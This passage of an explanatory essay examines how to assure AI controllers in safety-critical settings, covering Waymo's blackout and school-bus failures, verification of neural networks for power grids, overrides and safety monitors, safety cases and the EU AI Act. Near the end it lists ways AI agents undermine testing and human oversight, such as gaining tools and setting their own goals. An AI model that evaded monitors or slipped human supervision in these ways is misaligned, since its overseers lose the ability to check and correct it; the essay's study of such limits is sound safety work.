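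Stalled cars can then block others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, an expert on the law of automated driving, noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking each other. An assistant may have to free a particular car before the ones behind it can move, which is hard to arrange if the company's software treats every car as independent.

A tester could have driven one car up to a dark signal a million times without finding this failure, because it also depended on how many other cars needed help at that moment. The blackout was also a common cause of several problems that afternoon. It darkened the signals, slowed the traffic and cut the power at Waymo's facilities.

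### Waymo's fix and its critics

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark part of a city as blacked out, so that cars there ask for fewer confirmations. This should shorten the queue, but it removes a precaution when the streets are unusually chaotic. The 7,000 crossings are only partial evidence for the new behaviour, because in some of them a person had confirmed that the car could go.

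Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble started. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that the outage was "not an edge case" because California often loses power.

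Waymo told the city's supervisors that it had kept operating because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. The power company's forecasts of when power would return had also been too optimistic, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The city's emergency director disputed part of Waymo's account, saying that trouble with the cars began almost immediately.

The critics are right that the blackout was foreseeable. They worry more about an earthquake, which could damage roads and phone networks as well as traffic signals. Waymo's map of blacked-out areas would do little to help a car that cannot reach a remote assistant.

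### What an average over miles hides

The events of that evening barely show in Waymo's safety record, which would include a crash into a stalled Waymo but not a delayed ambulance. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman argues that overall failure rates can hide concentrations of risk that matter a great deal to the public.

An average also does not distinguish scattered failures from simultaneous ones. Suppose each of 1,000 cars blocks a street once a year. The rate per mile is the same whether the cars fail independently or all at once. Independent failures would block about three streets a day, which tow trucks can easily handle, but a single event that stopped every car would block 1,000 streets in one evening.

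The amount of evidence about shared events depends on how long the service has run in each city, and hardly at all on miles. Doubling the number of cars would double the miles but not the time in each city. Waymo's public service began in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024, which adds up to about 15 city-years by mid-2026. If a certain kind of disaster had never happened in that time, then by the rule of three, it could still strike each city as often as once every five years.

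A larger fleet can itself create the hazard. With a tenth of the cars, the same blackout would have produced roughly a tenth of the requests, and the assistants might have kept up. The clean record from smaller outages came from a smaller fleet, so it did not show how the larger one would cope.

### New software and new cities

Waymo's 271.3 million miles also combine driving by many versions of its software. The company argues that researchers commonly pool versions and that separate figures would be statistically weak. The pooled figures can show how the fleet has affected safety so far, but they don't isolate the safety of the latest version, which is the one passengers now ride with.

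Suppose Waymo releases a new version every two months. At 4 million miles a week, each version drives about 35 million miles. At the crash rate recorded so far, a version would average 0.4 serious-injury crashes in that time. A version three times as dangerous would average about 1.2, but would have none 31% of the time. Engineers who counted only serious-injury crashes would therefore often miss a large deterioration before the next update arrived. They can also track minor crashes and near misses, which are more frequent, but these may have different causes from serious crashes.

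Even a deliberate repair needs new evidence that it works. US drivers must stop when a school bus is letting children on or off. In December 2025, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars to correct software that had let them drive past stopped school buses. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that its cars had done so at least 19 times in Austin since the start of the school year. In early 2026, School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision with Student* reported that the cars were still passing stopped buses despite several attempts to correct the problem. A fleet can therefore be much safer than human drivers on average and still repeatedly break an important rule.

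Moving to a new city changes the operational profile. Human drivers have 0.10 serious-injury crashes per million miles on the streets Waymo uses in Phoenix, and 0.39 in San Francisco. The insurance institute found that Waymo's rate of reportable crashes was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though that sample was small.

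A new city can quickly supply convincing evidence about injury crashes, but evidence about serious-injury crashes takes longer. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, with about seven injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 56. It had no serious-injury crashes, but human drivers would have had only about two, with a 15% chance of having none. For serious injuries, Waymo still has to rely on its results in other cities. Carol Flannagan, a road safety researcher at the University of Michigan, considers the consistency between cities a strength of the data. That consistency makes good results more likely in a similar city, but it is little guide to results in a city with snow.

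### What the records leave out

Assessors can use only what someone recorded and released. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo at first refused to tell the regulator how many cars had stalled in the blackout, calling the number a trade secret. Waymo published the figure three weeks later. At the city's hearing in March, it still declined to say how long the cars had blocked traffic.

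The figure is also imprecise, because the 1,593 stops include cars held up by ordinary congestion. Waymo says it cannot always tell whether a car needed help unless an expert reviews each stop.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated how much this kind of missing detail can matter. They considered a safety monitor that repeatedly decides whether to allow a car's planned manoeuvre or intervene. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly (a false alarm) or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre (a miss). A detailed log records which of the two occurred, while a coarse log records only that the monitor failed.

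Both logs support the same claim until the monitor first fails, after which they can support very different ones. Salako and Muhammad used conservative Bayesian inference, which finds the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs. In one example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then fails once. With the coarse log, the assessor regains 95% confidence after roughly 10 billion further correct decisions. With the detailed log, it takes about 10 trillion, or 1,000 times as many.

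A more detailed log can lower confidence in a monitor. A good monitor might be one that almost never misses a danger and whose rare failures are nearly all false alarms. If the detailed log records a miss, a monitor of this kind is very unlikely to have produced it, so a cautious assessor must take seriously the possibility that the monitor is bad. A coarse log does not distinguish misses from false alarms, so the same failure could have been a false alarm. If the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor would practically never fail in the way observed, the worst-case confidence drops to zero, and no amount of failure-free operation restores it.

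An assessor who has only the coarse log can stay cautious by calculating the confidence for every possible mix of false alarms and misses, then using the lowest. The resulting figures are worst cases, and many reasonable assessors would end up more confident. The study covers only missing detail, not wrong entries or unnoticed failures, and its results apply only until the software or the environment changes.

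Engineers cannot always tell from even a detailed log which decisions were right. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one, or there may never have been any danger. Engineers have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, so the operational evidence again depends partly on a simulator.

### Learning at the public's expense

Some evidence from operation comes from accidents. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and the US National Transportation Safety Board is investigating. Engineers will learn from the crash, as they did from the blackout, but the people harmed or delayed had not agreed to take part in testing.

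In Waymo's defence, human drivers would have had about 55 more serious-injury crashes over the same distance. Waymo also cites RAND modelling in which releasing cars only slightly safer than people prevents more harm than waiting years for much better ones. This is a strong argument if the cars are safer, but nobody could be sure of that from road mileage when the service began. The people who bear the risk also may not be the ones who benefit, as when a patient is in a delayed ambulance and the crash prevented was elsewhere.

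A company can limit the exposure by starting with a small fleet. Salako and Muhammad point to a method in which the fleet grows in stages, each justified by safe operation in the previous one. This works well for crashes that cars have independently, but badly for failures that depend on the size of the fleet, like the queue in San Francisco, because these appear only after the fleet has grown.

### A grid has no fleet

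Almost all of these limits are tighter for the grid controller. Waymo learns from thousands of cars at once, while a single grid provides one system-year of evidence per year. After ten years without a dangerous failure, the grid's owner could claim with 95% confidence only that such failures happen less often than about once every three years, compared with the target of once in 10,000 years.

Shared events are the most serious problem for a grid controller because everything on a grid is connected, so nearly every failure that matters is a shared event. For robotaxis, shared events are an exception that the average hides. Software changes are the next most serious problem. If engineers retrain the controller every year, the current version never has more than a year of experience. A change of city matters less because the grid stays where it is, but its operational profile still shifts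 as people install solar panels and summers get hotter.

The public is also more exposed to failures in a power grid. Waymo ended the disruption by taking its cars off the streets, but a grid's owner cannot shut off the electricity, so human operators or older software must be ready to take over within seconds.

The owner can gather some evidence safely by running the controller in shadow mode, where it recommends actions but people stay in charge. With a decision every five minutes, it would make about 105,000 recommendations a year. If it disagreed with the operators on one in 1,000, engineers would have about 105 cases to study. This would reveal common mistakes at little expense. But the controller's choices would not affect the grid, so engineers would have to simulate what their effects would have been, as they do for a car that braked.

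Several owners could instead pool their experience, but 100 similar grids with the same controller would still need 300 years to show that it meets the target. Neighbouring grids would also go through the same heatwaves and power swings, so their results would not be independent.

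## Proofs and enforced limits

Operating experience on a single grid accumulates too slowly to show that its AI controller is safe, and nobody can test every scenario. Engineers can provide more assurance by proving that the controller's decisions stay within a limit throughout a range of conditions, or by building a simpler device that enforces the limit whatever the controller decides.

### How a proof covers a range

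Suppose a very small neural network sets the load on a transformer, as a percentage of its rating:

load = 60 + 0.3 × D + a − 2 × b,

where D is demand as a percentage of its peak, a is the number of degrees by which the air is hotter than 25 °C, and b is the number by which it is hotter than 30 °C. Both a and b are zero in cooler air. Many neural networks consist of units like these, which output zero up to a threshold and rise steadily above it.

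The owner wants to know that the load never exceeds 100% while the air is between 20 and 40 °C and demand is between 50% and 100% of its peak. A verifier, which is a program that searches for proofs, works out the range of each term. Demand adds at most 30. Over the whole temperature range, a can be as high as 15 and b as low as 0, so the load cannot exceed 60 + 30 + 15 − 0 = 105%. This bound is too pessimistic, because a reaches 15 only at 40 °C, while b is 0 only up to 30 °C. The verifier therefore splits the range and tries again:

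| Air temperature | a | b | Load cannot exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–40 °C | 0 to 15 | 0 to 10 | 105% |
| 20–30 °C | 0 to 5 | 0 | 95% |
| 30–40 °C | 5 to 15 | 0 to 10 | 105% |
| 30–35 °C | 5 to 10 | 0 to 5 | 100% |
| 35–40 °C | 10 to 15 | 5 to 10 | 95% |

The pieces from 20 to 30, 30 to 35 and 35 to 40 °C cover the whole range, and the load stays within 100% in each. This proves the limit for every combination of temperature and demand, including 31.274 °C with demand at 88.1%. A tester who ran thousands of combinations would have seen loads of up to 95%, the true maximum, but could not have ruled out a higher load between the tested points without knowing how sharply the network's output can change with its inputs.

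Practical verifiers work in much the same way. α,β-CROWN, one of the best, uses sloping lines instead of fixed ranges because they follow the network more closely. It can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics chip, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026). *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) explains that it returns "true", "false" or, if it runs out of time, "unknown".

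The verifier can run out of time because it has to account for every possible pattern of units being on or off inside the network. With 300 units, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A verifier can often rule out enormous groups of patterns with one calculation, but no known method does this quickly for every network.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 round of an annual contest between verifiers, which α,β-CROWN won. The problems included an image network with 138 million parameters, but some of the questions about it concerned changes to a single pixel. The contest's vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, had only two or three layers.

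### What verifiers have achieved for power grids

Grid operators use software to find the cheapest way to run their power stations without breaking any limit. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to do this faster. The networks had three hidden layers of 75 to 250 units each. The grids had 57 to 793 buses, the points where lines, power stations and customers connect. One type of neural network, which predicts the voltage at every bus, was about 7,000 to 60,000 times as fast as conventional software.

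The proofs allow every customer load to vary separately between 60% and 100% of its normal maximum. The largest grid has 503 loads, so even two levels for each would make about 10¹⁵¹ scenarios. The researchers trained some networks in the ordinary way and others with a penalty for a high worst-case bound. For the networks that predict voltages, the table shows how far a voltage could stray outside its permitted range, as a percentage of normal voltage:

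| Grid | Worst case in 5,000 tests, with the penalty | Proven limit, ordinary training | Proven limit, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0% | 344% | 13% |
| 118 buses | 2% | 132% | 38% |
| 300 buses | 8% | 273% | 37% |
| 793 buses | 5% | 5,300% | 35% |

Tests give a lower limit on the worst case, and proofs give an upper limit. On the largest grid, the true worst case for the network trained with the penalty lies between 5% and 35%. That is a wide gap when a typical permitted range extends only 5% either side of normal. Stopping each search after 100 to 300 seconds may account for some of the gap. Giraud and colleagues accept that operators may need a tighter limit than 35% before they use such a network.

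They also call this the first complete verification of all the operating limits for networks of this kind on large grids. In most cases, they proved only how badly a network could break a limit, but in a few they proved that it never would. On the 57-bus grid, for example, the network trained with the penalty does not overload a line at any demand in the range.

On the largest grid, the penalty raised the average mismatch between the power a customer needed and the power the network's solution supplied from about 10% to 15%. The proofs cover only one moment on a grid with a fixed layout, so engineers need a new proof if a line fails. Accounting for limits on how fast a power station can change its output remains future work.

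### Enforcing a limit whatever the AI does

Engineers can limit the harm an AI controller does without proving anything about its network. In a design called Simplex, a monitor switches control from the AI to a simpler, verified controller when the system nears a safety limit. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends this design for systems that contain large AI models, because verification methods scale badly to models of that size.

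A gentler version adjusts the AI's commands instead of replacing them. Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026), in *Power System CBFs*, developed such a filter for a grid's frequency and voltage. In its simplest form, the method tracks the remaining margin h, such as the number of degrees between a transformer's temperature and its limit. The filter accepts a command only if

rate of change of h ≥ −k × h,

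where k is a constant. With k at 0.1 per minute, a transformer 20 °C below its limit may warm by up to 2 °C a minute. At 5 °C below, it may warm by half a degree a minute, and at the limit it may not warm at all. If a command would break this rule, the filter substitutes the closest one that obeys it. Albustami and colleagues then calculated an envelope around every path the filtered grid could take, given a range of forecast errors. They certified that two standard test grids, the larger with 39 buses, would stay within their limits.

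Some limits are easier to enforce than others. Giraud and colleagues point out that a device can cap a generator's output, whereas voltages and line flows depend on the whole grid. *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (Hussain, Farrokhabadi and Zareipour, 2026) describes a method that corrects each action of a learned controller to fit the limits of the equipment it operates, but the safety of the method as a whole relies on probabilistic bounds.

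An override is also much easier to test than an AI controller. Suppose the AI would overheat a transformer once a year, and the override fails one time in 10,000 when needed. If these failures are independent, the transformer overheats once in 10,000 years, which is the owner's target. By the rule of three, 30,000 tests without a failure would support the override's failure rate of one in 10,000, and a device that compares one temperature with one limit could run them in a few days. But suppose one in 100 of the AI's failures happens because a sensor reads too low, and the override uses the same sensor. The transformer would then overheat about once a century, so the override needs its own sensor.

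An override protects only against harms that its designers expressed as limits. One that monitors temperatures will not react if the AI cuts power to a hospital to reduce the load on a transformer. An override must also act while a safe option remains, and one that detects empty batteries at the start of the evening peak is too late.

### The heatwave with an override

The heatwave in Dalrymple's example shows what an override can do. Suppose three transformers, each rated at 100 megawatts, supply a district in air at 40 °C. To use invented but plausible numbers, the hottest part of each transformer eventually settles at

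temperature = air temperature + 75 × (load / rating)²,

and must stay below 120 °C. It warms slowly, covering about 63% of the remaining difference every three hours. While rooftop solar panels are producing, each transformer carries 80 megawatts and stays at 88 °C.

Cloud then raises the total load from 240 to 270 megawatts. The AI controller, which has never met this combination, puts 120 megawatts on one transformer and 75 on each of the others. The overloaded transformer warms towards 148 °C. After about 1 hour 50 minutes it reaches 115 °C, and an override disconnects it before it is damaged.

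The other two must now carry 135 megawatts each, which would eventually take them to 177 °C. About 70 minutes later they also reach 115 °C, and their overrides disconnect them. All three transformers are undamaged, but the whole district has lost power. A better fallback would avoid this:

| Response when the first transformer reaches 115 °C | Load on each working transformer | Temperature it would settle at | Customers cut off |
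|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect it | 135 MW on two | 177 °C | All, after about 70 minutes |
| Disconnect it and cut off 80 MW of demand | 95 MW on two | 108 °C | 30% |
| Share the load equally | 90 MW on three | 101 °C | None |

Sharing the load is the best response, and it needs the most complicated override. Disconnecting a transformer takes one sensor and one switch, but to share the load, the override must control other parts of the grid, predict where the power will flow and have working communications. Engineers then have much more to check, and if the override takes over enough of the controller's work, they face the same problem checking it as they had with the controller.

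The fallback therefore needs its own assurance, including tests of what happens when many overrides act together. Power plants' protective disconnections acted together in the Iberian blackout, as did Waymo's requests for remote help in San Francisco.

### A narrower domain and larger margins

An easier measure is to let the AI control the grid only in conditions it handles well. If the owner excludes the most extreme of the five levels for each of the 20 conditions, the number of scenarios falls by almost 99%, from 9.5 × 10¹³ to 1.1 × 10¹². That is still far too many to run, but the remaining scenarios are milder, and engineers have a smaller region to cover with proofs.

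Giraud and colleagues measured how much this helps by narrowing the range of demand from 60–100% towards a single level of 80%. For a second type of network, which sets the power stations' output and voltage, nearly all the proven violations fell almost to zero. But when the range is close to a single level, a proof covers little more than a test does. For the networks that predict voltages, large violations remained possible even in very small ranges.

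Operators must take over the grid whenever conditions leave the narrower domain. They usually have a day or more of warning before a heatwave, but a sudden rise in voltage may leave them less than a minute, which is too little time to take over. They would also take over in the most difficult conditions, having lost practice at running the grid in ordinary ones.

The owner can also leave larger margins. Cutting the same invented transformer's permitted load from 100% to 90% raises the air temperature it can withstand from 45 °C to 59 °C. This margin protects the transformer from extra heat whether or not anyone foresaw the cause. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that engineers could build such a margin into software, but a margin on the equipment can make up for some of the AI controller's mistakes.

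Margins cost money, however. Dalrymple reports that balancing supply and demand costs Britain's grid over £3 billion a year, and that caution wastes renewable energy. One reason to use AI is to run the grid closer to its limits. An owner who adds large margins to make the AI safe gives up part of that benefit.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple's remedy combines proof with monitoring, and became a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) called Safeguarded AI. Experts first write a mathematical model of one setting, such as a single power grid. With help from AI, they turn safety requirements into equations, such as a minimum voltage or a minimum duration of backup power. An AI system then produces a controller and a proof that it meets those requirements in the model. Before anyone uses the controller, a separate program checks the proof, so nobody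 has to trust the AI that wrote it. Operators then monitor whether the real grid still fits the model.

The proof can be a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but much easier to check. The margin h in the filter is a simple example. Finding a suitable formula for h may take a long search, but a checker only has to confirm that there is always a permitted command that satisfies the rule.

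The programme has since turned away from power grids. In April 2025 it funded nine teams to work on safety guarantees for particular uses, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). That November it cancelled an £18 million plan to develop specialised AI for the method. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably gain many of the necessary skills anyway.

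ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for uses in physical systems and chose cybersecurity as the main application. Nora Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme is now spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Ammann's revised programme plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, gives the end of 2027 as the programme's finishing date and still lists grid balancing as a possible use.

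One of the early projects concerned electricity. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes research on coordinating millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries. It lists two results, a learning method that respects the network's limits and a demonstration that AI data centres could help steady the grid's frequency. The Oxford group does not present either as proved safe, and ARIA has not announced a grid controller with such a proof. Dalrymple's remedy therefore remains untried on grids. ARIA's change of direction does not show that it would fail there, because ARIA made the change for other reasons.

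### What the model leaves out

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini raised two objections to relying on proofs. A proof may contain a mistake, though they expected better techniques to make this much rarer. Their more fundamental objection was that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. The proof does not cover any condition the engineers leave out of the description.

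Engineers in Spain, for example, could have proved a controller safe by assuming, as the grid operator did, that every power plant followed the voltage rules. The proof would have been correct, but it would not have applied on the day of the blackout because that assumption was false. Newer methods still have similar gaps. The analysis by Albustami and colleagues applies only between switching events such as disconnections, and the Iberian grid collapsed through a rapid series of them.

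The safety requirement can also be incomplete. One of Dalrymple's example requirements is that the voltage never drop below a certain level. A controller could meet that requirement and still let the voltage rise too high, as it did in Spain.

Even the neural network in a proof is idealised, because many verifiers treat its arithmetic as exact, whereas computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues report that the organisers of the 2026 contest had to tighten their rules because rounding could decide whether a borderline case counted as a violation. A small margin usually solves that problem. Zheng and colleagues are more concerned about the links between sensors, AI models and physical equipment, where information can get lost. They argue that a proof about a model is useful in practice only when engineers connect it to what the whole system must do.

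One advantage of proofs over tests here is that they can cover an effect without naming its cause. Engineers can write a proof that allows any three substations to fail at any moment, and it will also cover a cyberattack that nobody imagined, provided the attack does nothing worse. They can also allow each plant to absorb anything from none to all of the reactive power it should. But the more failures they allow, the harder a proof is to find, and if they allow too many, no controller can keep the grid running.

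### Whether monitoring can catch the difference

Defenders of proof reply that operators can detect when the grid stops fitting the model. This works well for slow changes that sensors measure. Suppose one of the three transformers is carrying 90 megawatts when its cooling pump fails, and it starts to warm from 101 °C towards 121 °C. After about 50 minutes, the transformer is 5 °C hotter than the model predicts, and the monitor raises an alarm. Operators then have another eight hours to reduce the load before the transformer reaches 120 °C.

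The same method would have been hard to use in Spain on the day of the blackout. The first large disconnection came within a minute of the voltage starting to climb, too soon for operators to respond by hand. Comparing each plant with the model in the preceding weeks might have revealed the problem in time, but this would have required data on every plant, including the many rooftop solar units that operators could not monitor.

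Some mismatches produce no signal until it is too late. At North Hyde, moisture had entered a transformer's bushing years before the fire. A monitor that compared only voltages, loads and temperatures with a model might have found nothing wrong until the bushing failed.

A more sensitive monitor raises more false alarms. If it checks the grid every five minutes and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks, it will needlessly hand control to the fallback about ten times a year, and each handover carries a risk. The owner therefore needs to test both how often the monitor raises a false alarm and how often it misses a real mismatch, but can test for misses only with mismatches that someone has thought of.

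### What AI changes

AI systems that write machine-checked proofs greatly reduce the labour of proof. Ammann points to an earlier US military research programme that used software with mathematical proofs of correctness, including the core of an operating system. The software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with people aboard. The method did not spread because the work of proving grew too quickly with the size of the system, but Ammann expects AI to change that. This use of AI is also reaching control systems. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), language models write certificates, which conventional solvers or the proof-checking language Lean then check.

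A small, well-tested checker rejects a faulty proof whoever wrote it, which largely answers Littlewood and Strigini's objection about mistakes. AI also makes proofs easier to maintain, because it can look for a new one overnight when engineers retrain the controller or add a power line. A clean test record from before such a change would lose much of its value.

AI cannot prove that an unsafe controller is safe, however capable it becomes, but it may find the scenario in which the controller fails. A proof checker cannot verify that the model describes the real grid or that the requirements include everything that matters. Ammann acknowledges that trust becomes concentrated in these assumptions as proofs become easier to produce, and wants tools that help people examine them. An AI system might suggest a condition that the engineers forgot, such as a plant that does not follow instructions.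 The engineers would still need measurements from the grid to find out how its plants behave.

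## Stating what the evidence supports

Tests, searches, overrides and proofs each support a different claim about the grid controller, usually a narrower one than its owner wants to make. The owner wants to say that the controller causes less than one dangerous failure in 10,000 years. An assessor has to work out how much of that the evidence supports, and say plainly that the rest is unproven.

Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power state what their evidence supports in a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the main parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is material such as test results, and the argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. Most arguments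 also need assumptions, which the assessor accepts without full evidence.

It is easy to leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. A team may claim the controller is safe in heatwaves and point to 10,000 simulated heatwaves it survived, without explaining why the simulated heatwaves resemble real ones.

### A short safety case for the grid controller

Suppose the owner has fitted every transformer with an override that has its own temperature sensor and reduces the load if the transformer gets too hot. The testers have the following (invented) results:

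| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The controller passed about 420 tests that cover every 3-way combination | No listed combination of three levels is enough by itself to make the controller fail | Failures that need four or more conditions, an exact value or a particular order of events |
| It ran for 30,000 simulated years without a dangerous failure | Less than one dangerous failure in 10,000 years in the simulator, with 95% confidence | Anything the simulator cannot produce |
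| A search found 12 rare failures; engineers repaired them before the other tests, and a repeat search found none | The known weak points are gone | How often other failures occur, and regions the search did not reach |
| The override passed 30,000 tests | It fails less than once in every 10,000 times it is needed, with 95% confidence | Every harm except overheating |

The argument about transformers combines two of these results. An override had to act about once every two simulated years. If this happens no more than once a year on the real grid, as the assessor assumes, a transformer will overheat less than once in 10,000 years. This estimate includes overheating caused by a broken cooling pump, even though pumps are not in the list of 20 conditions, because the override responds to the temperature whatever the cause.

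No override protects against high voltage, so that claim depends entirely on the simulator, in which every power station follows instructions. The assessor also assumes that the simulated weather has realistic extremes, that the test oracle recognises every dangerous failure, and that nobody retrains the controller. The most the assessor can write is something like this:

"With the present software and grid layout, a transformer will overheat less than once in 10,000 years if the overrides are needed no more than once a year. In simulation, all dangerous failures together occur less than once in 10,000 years. We have no evidence about power stations that do not follow instructions, or about cyberattacks."

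The owner may still want one figure for the real grid. Suppose the assessor would be 95% confident in the simulated failure rate if every assumption held, but sees a 10% chance that the simulator leaves out an important cause of failure and a 5% chance that the oracle misses some failures. Together these doubts come to at most 20%, so the assessor can be at least 80% confident that the rate holds on the real grid. Simulating more years would reduce only the 5% doubt due to sampling error.

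Although an owner may not welcome a figure of 80%, Littlewood and Strigini argue that revealing limited grounds for confidence before deployment is "a benefit, not a defect" of using probabilities.

### Rules for scenarios that nobody listed

Safety standards for self-driving cars already address unlisted scenarios. The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the specification or the system's performance is inadequate. Its goal is the absence of unreasonable risk from these shortcomings (ISO, 2022). Developers have to show that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown, unsafe ones, according to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*. They therefore keep looking for hazardous scenarios and dealing with the causes, so that fewer remain unknown.

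Engineers have difficulty knowing when they have looked enough. Birkemeyer and Schaefer, in *Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems*, criticise the standard for not defining sufficient coverage or giving engineers a way to judge whether a set of scenarios is good. They reviewed 150 articles on generating scenarios and found no method that met both of the standard's demands. Combination methods were good at covering the possible scenarios, and search methods were good at finding hazardous ones.

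Birkemeyer and Schaefer propose measuring a test suite by planting errors in the software and counting how many the suite exposes. They tried this on a cruise control system with about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ possible scenarios and 62 planted errors. Suites that covered every pair of features exposed more errors than suites that covered each feature only once. Random suites typically did about as well, but their results varied more. In small suites, choosing random values for quantities such as speed and rain worked better than using levels chosen by experts. The method gives testers a useful way to compare suites, but somebody had to think of each planted error, so a high score is little evidence that a suite would expose unknown hazards.

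The Good–Turing estimate is a rough measure of how often something new will turn up. Suppose engineers sort 3,000 randomly chosen hours of grid operation into kinds of scenario, and 12 of those kinds appear exactly once. The chance that another random hour will bring a kind they have not seen is then about 12/3,000, or 0.4%, which is equivalent to about 35 hours a year. The estimate depends on how finely the engineers divide the scenarios, and it does not show whether the new ones will be dangerous.

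UL 4600, a US standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, requires a safety case. Its third edition added self-driving lorries (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). The standard lists topics the case must address and gives criteria for assessing it. It does not prescribe what the case should look like, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*.

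UL 4600 relies on safety performance indicators to detect surprises after deployment. According to *ANSI/UL 4600 Basics* (2020), these measurements show, among other things, whether the assumptions in the safety case are true. The grid's owner could count how often the overrides act. If the true rate were once a year, the chance of three or more in a given month would be only about one in 11,000, so three in the first month would be strong evidence that the assumption is false. The owner could find out within weeks that the argument for the target failure rate was wrong, although confirming that rate from operation alone would take 30,000 years.

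### What the EU's AI Act requires

Under Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, a company that provides an AI system classed as high-risk must identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks". It must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has defined in advance, and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. It must also use data from the system's operation to evaluate other risks that may emerge.

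The Act therefore does not require anyone to test every scenario. But "reasonably foreseeable" can cover more than the scenarios a team has listed. For example, after the Iberian blackout, a company that did not test for power stations failing to follow instructions would find it hard to call such failures unforeseeable.

Article 9 gives no figure for an acceptable failure rate. Technical standards could fill in some of the detail, but they are late. An October 2026 update to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the European standards bodies had published only one of the requested standards for high-risk AI, which covers quality management.

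The high-risk rules have been late too. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed those for critical infrastructure to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Rules for AI in regulated products follow on 2 August 2028. Systems in use before the December 2027 date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, as McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains. Existing systems that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030. Whether a neural network stays exempt could depend on whether retraining counts as a significant change.

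Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, an AI system on a power grid is high-risk only if it directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm and its user is an organisation that the authorities have designated as critical. The Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* classifies software as high-risk if it detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns. It excludes software that forecasts demand, because other systems handle the core safety functions.

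The grid controller can cut off some customers to protect the rest, so it probably counts as high-risk. But an owner who added separate overrides might argue that the overrides perform the safety function and the AI only optimises the grid. The draft examples do not settle this case. If regulators accepted the argument, the AI might not have to meet the Act's testing requirements, even though its decisions determine how often the overrides have to act.

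### What testers of AI agents can no longer assume

A safety case is harder to write when the system is an AI agent that chooses its own tools and sources of information. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them. They argue that agents weaken all eight:

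| What testers usually assume | How an agent can undermine it |
|---|---|
| They can describe the relevant behaviour and divide it into groups | It puts together new sequences of actions while it works |
| They can specify the inputs | It decides which sources to consult |
| They know every tool and system it will connect to | It may gain tools or helper agents after the tests |
| Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | A small early difference can change every later step |
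| Results remain valid until someone declares a change | Its stored memory changes its behaviour while the software stays the same |
| Its objective stays fixed | It sets and reorders its own intermediate goals |
| Tests of a component predict how it will behave in the whole system | Its inputs are the unpredictable outputs of other agents |
| A person can supervise it and step in | It acts too fast, or people start to approve its proposals by habit |

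One of the study's examples shows why grouping fails. An agent proposes two reassignments of military units. The first moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The second removes the unit screening the main force, an hour before that force goes into action. A tester who grouped both as "unit reassignments" and tried only the first would miss the danger in the second.

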